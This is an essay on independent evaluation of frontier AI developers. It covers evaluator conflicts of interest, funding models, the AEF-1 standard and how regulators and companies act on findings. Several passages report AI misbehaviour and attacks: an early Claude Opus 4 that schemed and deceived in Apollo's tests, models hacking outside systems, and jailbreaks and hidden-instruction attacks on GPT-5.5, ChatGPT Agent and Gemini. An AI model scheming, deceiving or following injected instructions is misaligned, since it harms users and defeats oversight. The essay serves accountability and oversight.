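When Anthropic redacts evidence, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of each passage it removes. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the passage, but if Anthropic released the text two years later, when it was no longer commercially valuable, anyone could confirm that nobody had altered it since. If the redacted text were very short, such as a number between 1.00 and 3.00, a competitor could compute the fingerprints of all 201 possibilities and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the text before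 computing the fingerprint prevents this.

A promise to publish redacted material later would discourage companies from redacting things merely because they were embarrassing, but it wouldn't help a government that had to decide this year whether AI research was accelerating dangerously.

None of these techniques can replace judgment. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Proving the numbers genuine wouldn't settle what they meant. It would be more useful for a second team to read the same evidence in confidence and publish its own verdict. The UK AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate, since it already works with Anthropic on model safety and security and doesn't compete with it.

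## Who chooses, pays and employs the evaluator

A second team reading the same evidence would be useful only if it felt free to disagree with the developer. Evaluators can lose that freedom without being bribed. They may need the next fee or invitation, want a job at the company, have friends there, or be funded by people who own part of the company. AI evaluation is too young to have produced good evidence on how much this matters, but there is some from pollution control, medicine and accounting.

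### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly moved about half of the plants to a new system with four changes:

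1. The auditor was no longer the plant's choice. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers went back to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed the audit, but at least 52 of those were over the limit. A clean report was therefore almost worthless, because it lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the rule from 59% to 56% at best.

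Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. If that reduction applied to the figures for particulate matter, a plant with a clean report would have had only about a 20% chance of being in violation. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average across pollutants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They became more honest only at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better people. An evaluator that defends its independence by citing its staff's integrity may be right about the staff, but their integrity may not be enough to keep its evaluations honest.

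The plants got the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The audits also covered something easy to check, since an engineer can put a probe into the same chimney a few weeks later. Nobody can measure whether a developer was right to call the risk of a catastrophe "low". The plants also had no legal right to refuse an audit.

### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of 100 unsponsored trials found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored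 studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

This distortion is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, and some of it may be innocent, reflecting companies' skill at picking drugs that work. But the usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference, and the sponsored studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A sponsor can run a careful trial and still help its product by comparing it with a weak dose of a rival drug. The AI equivalent would be a competent evaluation that the developer already expected its model to do well on.

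### Accounting after Enron

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, the firm earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen ignored problems rather than risk upsetting a valuable client.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the lead partner on an audit has to step aside after five years. Independent directors choose the auditor instead of managers. If a company hires a finance chief who worked on its audit in the past year, the accounting firm can't do the next audit. A public board, funded by a compulsory levy on companies, inspects the auditors' work.

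These rules applied to all listed companies, so there is no equivalent of the Gujarat experiment for them. The evidence on fees is weaker than the Enron story suggests. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between an auditor's consulting income from a struggling company and its willingness to warn that the company might fail. Auditors also fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation, which gives them a reason to issue such warnings. The evidence for inspections is stronger. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that foreign auditors the American board could inspect issued more of these warnings than those it couldn't.

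Congress added inspections and restricted auditors' conflicts of interest, but American companies still choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment got rid of.

### Whether evaluators should charge for their work

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and won't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. However, the companies it assesses give it a large quantity of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

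Apollo Research charges for its evaluations and argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries. It says it generally asks for the market rate until a better arrangement exists. It accepts no fee that depends on the result and no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in that company's evaluation.

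Banning fees that depend on the result still leaves evaluators with a financial reason to please the developer, who decides whether to hire them again. Suppose each engagement is worth $1 million to an evaluator, and a developer renews 90% of the time after a friendly report but 60% of the time after a critical one. An evaluator that is always friendly can expect nine more engagements, while one that is always critical can expect one and a half. Being friendly is worth an extra $7.5 million, more than seven times the fee for one engagement, even though every contract could truthfully state that payment didn't depend on the findings.

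The calculation is the same if the $1 million is the value of data that the evaluator can't get elsewhere. METR's refusal of fees therefore removes the pressure that comes from payment, but not the pressure that comes from needing the developer's data. Appointing the evaluator for a fixed term of several years, which the developer couldn't cut short, would do more to reduce both.

### AEF-1 and the five conditions

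The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a standard for individual evaluations, with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. Evaluators must show that the developer had no organisational or financial control over them, and must disclose potential conflicts, including shares in the developer or its competitors. Early adopters include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which helped to write it. SecureBio has also published its own reports on models it tested before release, including GPT-5.5. Adoption by evaluators that helped to write the standard is a start, but acceptance by developers would mean more.

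In September 2026 the forum added demands on the developers, in the open letter AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make a reward depend on the findings.
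2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and encourages them to say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Developers may remove only certain kinds of sensitive information, and only through a process with a time limit.
4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, in court or otherwise, and evaluators have funding they can count on in that case.
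5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one.

The signatories include Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Several others work for evaluators, including Transluce and METR, that stand to gain from the policy, though everyone signed in a personal capacity.

The fourth condition comes closest to Gujarat's central pool, because an evaluator with secure funding can risk annoying the company. But under the letter's conditions, the developer could still choose and pay the evaluator. The letter also has no equivalent of the engineers who repeated the measurements.

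### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behaviour, has made the most detailed attack on these rules. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he objects to the structure of the field, with billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities, the charities setting up evaluators, and staff moving between all three. A few days later, in December, he went through AEF-1 looking for loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without using the large literature on conflicts of interest, while medical journals manage with about one page.

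**Recent employment.** The AEF-1 checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not those who left such a job the month before or used to consult for one of these companies. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points to a METR employee who came from OpenAI and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's checklist doesn't mention the employee's old job. Bak-Coleman also names a co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o who had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its published account of that model.

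Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist, and the fix is easy. But a ban on former employees would exclude people who know where the problems are likely to be, including some who left because they thought the company was careless. A four-year disclosure rule would let readers judge, and an evaluator could keep staff from assessing a company they had just left.

During METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still answered "No" on the checklist, because talking about a job isn't the same as having one. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which Bak-Coleman cites, so it told readers more than the standard required. But the investigation took the equivalent of only two and a half full-time people, and in a team that small, one person's hope of a job could matter. American accounting rules are stricter: an auditor who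 starts job talks with a client must tell the audit firm, which must then take that person off the audit.

METR's warning about the pace of Anthropic's research doesn't look like a favour to a future employer, but readers can't rule out that it would have been harsher if METR's staff had no prospect of working at Anthropic.

**Control by a competitor.** AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't expressly bar that company's competitor from doing so. OpenAI could in theory finance an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held. American heart specialists have a better rule for writing treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion may take part, but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

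AEF-1 mentions shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares to his sister instead, which no specific item on the checklist covers. The standard's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably does, but people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. That is a reasonable answer about the investigation, but METR has since agreed to assess OpenAI again, and this time the tie exists from the start. The simplest remedy is for METR to keep that investigator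 off its work on OpenAI.

Friendships are harder to deal with because there are so many of them. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant in the same position would probably have to withdraw, and gives the example of an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited. METR can move offices fairly easily, but it would find it hard to hire experts on frontier AI who know nobody at Anthropic, because until recently the field was small enough for most people in it to have met.

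Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of another invitation from influencing an evaluator. He is right, and no other checklist could either, because the developer is free not to invite the evaluator back.

**Donors' stakes.** The last objection is that an evaluator can follow AEF-1 without revealing that its donors own part of an AI company. For example, METR lists Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, led Anthropic's 2021 investment round, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. METR's published ban on donations covers employees of frontier developers but not investors.

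It isn't obvious whether such a donor would push evaluators to be stricter or more lenient. Tallinn has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, and he presumably supports evaluators because he wants someone to find the companies' failings. But he would lose money if they found failings at Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell which motive is stronger, and he may not be sure himself. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the money reached the inspectors through a charity. Most people would at least want to know about the shares. METR could publish what it knows about its large donors' holdings without waiting for a new standard.

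Bak-Coleman has found ties, as well as gaps in the rules, but no conclusion that anyone changed because of them. He says his point concerns the structure and how it looks from outside, not individual motives. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy uses much the same test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that test, the evaluator in talks with Anthropic is harder for METR to defend than most of the other cases, because the conflict was ongoing and the team could have replaced that person.

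### Three cases

#### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, the day of the open letter, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pool or from government. Neither source of funding exists yet.

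The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a wider partnership that would include a joint business group, training in Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a product that the two would sell together. Dario Amodei called it the largest deployment ever of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier.

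This fails the letter's condition about other significant business, but it may well pass the test Anthropic set out a month later, that an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if it received Anthropic's whole billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its revenue.

But Enron paid Andersen $52 million in a year when the firm's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, which is roughly 0.6%. Andersen didn't depend on Enron either. The partners who looked after the client did, and so did their office in Houston. At Accenture, the people to worry about are in the business group that sells Claude. If Faculty found something alarming, its report could damage a product that thousands of its colleagues are paid to recommend. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, though it had split off before the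 Enron scandal and had nothing to do with the audit.)

Accenture knows how large companies use AI, which METR doesn't. Its deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also gives it less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, though it would still have a reason to judge both companies leniently.

#### Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, as part of a $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman notes that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

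Leaked secrets are probably a greater danger here than a biased verdict, because Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's staff will look inside OpenAI's models while a competitor may own part of their company. OpenAI knows this and has the strongest interest in preventing leaks, so it presumably thinks the contract protects it. The public has a different problem, because Goodfire may want more work from OpenAI and has an investor that competes with OpenAI. These pressures push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

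#### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems that it kept off the internet. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the test. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

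Epoch apologised and said it should have pushed harder to be open with them. Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set of solutions to check. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That doesn't prove OpenAI had cheated, since the public version was a different model and OpenAI used more computing power in its own test.

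No payment depended on the result, so the arrangement would have satisfied the letter's rule on rewards, but it failed on openness about terms. It was also unfair to other developers, who were competing on a test that OpenAI had bought and could read. Disclosure from the beginning would have solved the problem with the mathematicians, but competitors would still have had good reason to object.

### The charge of effective altruism

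Politicians have also attacked evaluators. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money or time, and many of its followers have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the most important ways to do that. Its donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration attacked the movement in September 2026 for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

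Curi reports that people have singled out individuals at METR over their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would police. An evaluator that is too friendly with Anthropic would probably understate the danger of its models, while one committed to the idea of AI doom would probably exaggerate it. METR's record doesn't fit the second pattern well, since METR has warned about the pace of AI research but agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low.

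A shared outlook can also do less obvious harm by limiting which questions evaluators ask. Evaluators who worry mainly about a model escaping human control may spend little time on chatbots that encourage suicide or on discrimination in hiring. The letter's second condition, on different viewpoints, is a sensible response to this. The letter's signatories include people outside effective altruism, such as Joy Buolamwini, known for her work on racial and gender bias in face recognition.

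The White House is not a neutral judge of evaluators. Curi writes that it favours letting the industry police itself, and an official told her that companies have the most expertise. But doubts about the field's independence go well beyond the administration, as Huo (2026) reported for American public radio in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Bak-Coleman's posts show no sympathy for the White House's position, yet he objects to many of the same funders. An evaluator whose findings are meant to settle disputes needs some trust from people who dislike its donors, and it won't gain that trust by showing that its critics have motives too.

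### Five ways to pay for evaluation

| Source of money | Who picks the evaluator | What it lacks compared with Gujarat |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | The developer | All four features |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator offers and the developer accepts | Random assignment, repeat checks and pay for accuracy |
| A pooled levy | The fund | Pay for accuracy, and random assignment unless the fund draws lots |
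| Government | A public authority | Usually pay for accuracy, and repeat checks unless the law provides for them |
| Insurers | The insurer | A common pool, random assignment and routine repeat checks |

Philanthropy has allowed METR to avoid taking fees from developers, but this funding is small and uncertain. In late 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main areas of work the following year. Donors can also lose interest or turn out to own shares in AI developers.

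Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI. The top companies' capital spending in 2025 ranged from about $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have contributed roughly $10 million to $50 million. The smallest contribution would have covered about two of METR's areas of work. Assessors would have to rotate, and they could report interference through a protected channel.

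The fund's weak point is how it would start. Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to start it with money from the Forum's founding members. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, but a company that disliked a finding could stop paying unless a law prevented it. American listed companies, by contrast, can't opt out of the levy that pays for inspections of their auditors.

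Governments already pay for some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, is one of METR's funders. The European AI Office has also held a workshop on what should count as a qualified and independent evaluator, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Public funding makes evaluators more independent of developers than other funding does, but it makes them depend on politicians, some of whom would cut off anyone connected to effective altruism.

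Insurers come closest to Gujarat's pay for accuracy, because they lose money if they charge too little to insure a dangerous product. Koivula and Tlaie cite the model's history with approval. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the TÜV inspection companies. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous. An insurer can't learn how to price the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, and it would run out of money long before it had paid for one. The field is also small enough that insurers and evaluators overlap. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the AI Underwriting Company, sits on METR's board.

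Almost nobody pays evaluators for accuracy, because someone has to know the right answer first. For narrow questions, where the answer can be known, a fund might hide known faults in a test system and pay evaluators partly by how many they found, with a penalty for false alarms. That would reward skill at finding faults, but it wouldn't show whether an evaluator's overall verdict on a company was right.

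Changing how evaluators are chosen would be easier, and it needn't wait for a law. Anthropic believes a pool would be better than paying Accenture directly, so it could give the money to an outside trustee and let the trustee choose the evaluator. Few organisations can do this work, and each has its own speciality, so a draw might have only two or three candidates. But a developer still couldn't count on getting the one it preferred, and the trustee could have another candidate repeat part of the work.

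## What happens after an evaluator reports a problem

An independent evaluator can find a serious fault, and the developer may still change nothing. Under most of the arrangements made in autumn 2026, the evaluator writes a report and the developer decides what to do about it.

### 154 findings without a public answer

The fullest evidence on how developers respond is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. Then they narrowed these down:

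- 211 findings were adverse. They came from actual tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of the findings also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- 25 of those 179 led to a specific and proportionate response that the company documented in public.

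A response counted only if the company took a definite step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly attributed that step to the finding. The other 154 findings, or 86%, had no such response. Policymakers made some documented use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but took binding action in only one case.

The 86% measures how often companies said nothing specific. They may still have acted, since a developer can fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%, but Casper's team would have counted the same public responses. Brundage and colleagues had already noted that companies report outside assessments inconsistently, mostly in the documents they publish with their own models.

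Some findings have no obvious fix, either. If an evaluator reports that a model is very good at virology, the developer may already have suitable filters in place. But the definition is generous in another way, because it counts a fix that the company describes whether or not anyone has checked that it works. (Casper is also a coauthor of the paper on auditing by Brundage and colleagues, so he came to the subject with a view.)

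The study therefore shows that buyers and legislators usually can't find out whether developers acted on a warning, but it can't show that developers ignore most warnings.

### Some fixes and a refusal

In summer 2025, the American government's testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

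Anthropic described a more extensive repair that September. The American and British institutes had found a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any forbidden request. Anthropic said it had restructured the safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic kept training the model and reported that later versions behaved much better. The advice was probably easy for Anthropic to accept, since it had found other faults in the early version and would have replaced it anyway.

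Google declined to fix a less serious problem. In September 2025 the security company FireTail told Google that an attacker could hide instructions to its Gemini model in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google replied that this wasn't a security bug because the attack depended on deceiving a user. Google may have been right, and FireTail sells protection against such attacks, but no one else could settle the disagreement.

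Developers seem to respond fastest when the fault is narrow, the fix is easy and the evaluator is a government institute. Public cases of a developer holding back a finished model because of an outside finding are much harder to find. Internal warnings don't always work either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

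### The GPT-5.5 safeguards

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute rated it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

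OpenAI planned to offer the model to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests from anyone it hadn't vetted. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The institute couldn't properly test that version, so it couldn't confirm the fix, and OpenAI released the model.

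Blocking the jailbreaks that testers have already found is easier than making new ones hard to find. Suppose, for illustration, that experts facing the old safeguards find a new jailbreak every six hours on average, and that the repair blocked only the ones they had reported. A second six-hour attempt would find nothing about 37% of the time, so one clean retest would be weak evidence that the repair had done more. The chance of finding nothing in 18 hours would be only 5%. The institute would therefore have needed a stable copy of the final version and a few days of its experts' time, a modest delay for a model of this kind.

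*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure for this situation, as part of a scheme in which licensed private bodies would verify AI systems:

1. The company documents what it changed and why, and sends this to the verifier and to the public body that oversees verifiers.
2. The verifier retests the system, with effort in proportion to the problem, in the settings where people use it.
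3. The verifier also checks whether the repair has caused related faults elsewhere.

The company and the oversight body would get the full report, including confidential material. Others would get the parts they need. For example, a business that uses a frontier model would learn how well the model performs in its own setting without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

Under this procedure, OpenAI couldn't have closed the matter by saying it had fixed the problem. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's account, goes further, arguing that no developer should decide for itself whether a model like GPT-5.5 is safe to release. He accepts that the new safeguards may have been sound, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning suspicious accounts. Someone who thinks developers should keep the final decision could still support compulsory retesting, since it would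 give developers better information.

### How far a finding can go

A finding can lead to anything from private advice to a halt. The table ranks these consequences by formal force, which doesn't always match their effect. For example, a damaging public report may worry a company more than a memo to its directors.

| Consequence | Current arrangements | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
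| Private advice | Expert testers who advise OpenAI; Goodfire at OpenAI; the American testing centre, which also reports to the White House | The developer |
| Publication | METR at Anthropic and OpenAI; Apollo Research at OpenAI; the UK AI Security Institute | The developer, under public pressure |
| Notice to the board | Transluce at OpenAI; the White House Accord | The directors |
| Notice to a regulator | The EU's Code of Practice; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | The regulator, within its legal powers |
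| Power to stop a release | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department, through export controls | The government |

At the weakest level, OpenAI asks specialists to try a model on realistic tasks from their field and give "structured input into our assessment". Their input can greatly improve the assessment, but they have no recourse if OpenAI ignores it.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's arrangement with its evaluators will create meaningful oversight. If Anthropic rejected a finding and put up with the bad press, METR could do nothing more under the agreement.

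No private evaluator in the table can stop a release. The authorities that can stop one do little of the deep testing inside companies, so their decisions depend heavily on whether the evaluators' findings reach them. A confidentiality agreement may prevent an evaluator from sending a finding to a regulator on its own initiative, and the American state laws require the developer, not the evaluator, to report.

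### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't itself require outside testing. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds that requirement for companies that sign it. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign.

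Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each serious risk, in addition to testing it themselves. The code allows two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process. It also doesn't need them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code suggests searching through, for example, a public call open for 20 business days.

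Both exceptions could matter a great deal. Developers often argue that a new model resembles an older one, a claim the public can't easily check. Evaluators are scarce, so a developer could easily use the other exception honestly, but one that wanted to avoid outsiders could also use it by offering them unattractive terms.

Developers must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why none took part. The regulator can therefore read the evaluators' findings, but the developer still makes the initial decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

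Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

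A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which gives it grounds to investigate. An outside finding could therefore lead to an alert, then a formal evaluation, then an order to withdraw the model. This is the most complete legal process any government has created for acting on findings about frontier AI, though it is only four months old. It mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market, so the Commission might never be able to act on a model that a developer used only internally in San Francisco.

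### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could comply by disclosing that it had used none.

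The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too, so an evaluator could go to the state directly if its contract allowed. But the law's whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees who work on these risks, and embedded evaluators usually aren't employed by the developer.

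New York's RAISE Act gives developers a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments of early 2026 made most of it consistent with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer it.

| Rule | Outside assessment | Maximum penalty |
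|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose their use of it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers disclose their use of it | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Promised by the companies that signed | None |

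SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is at most 0.2% of such a developer's revenue. The duty to be truthful may have more effect than the fine. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for failing to follow its published framework.

The argument for adding audits is that somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can act on it. CalMatters reported in October that California lawmakers wanted to make audits mandatory. In April, Transformer described an Illinois bill that would build on the two state laws by adding checks on whether companies comply with their own safety policies. AVERI endorsed the bill.

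Such a law would require developers to arrange outside assessments, rather than only disclose them. It would also need to specify what happens after a bad audit. If a company only had to publish the result, the auditor would have about as much power as METR has now, although the company could no longer avoid the audit by declining to invite an auditor.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord calls for:

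1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

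Existing board committees depend mainly on management for information, but under the accord the external auditor also reports to the committee. Directors who did nothing after the auditor reported a problem could not later claim that they hadn't been told about it.

But the accord creates no legal duties, so a developer that ignored its auditor would break a promise and face no sanction except embarrassment. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord does say that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Those present disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

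### What Congress might add

Federal law could strengthen the state rules or replace them with weaker ones. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft, released around the start of June 2026, that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. Representative Sam Liccardo had already declined to co-sponsor a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing, because it lacked what Liccardo called critical safety requirements.

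In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

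Going to court would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, which is a reasonable aim. But requiring the danger to be "imminent" would make evidence from pre-release tests hard to use, because it is almost always evidence of what could happen later. Suppose an evaluator found that a model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A judge might not call that grave danger imminent until somebody was trying to build one, and by then an open-weight model would have been widely copied.

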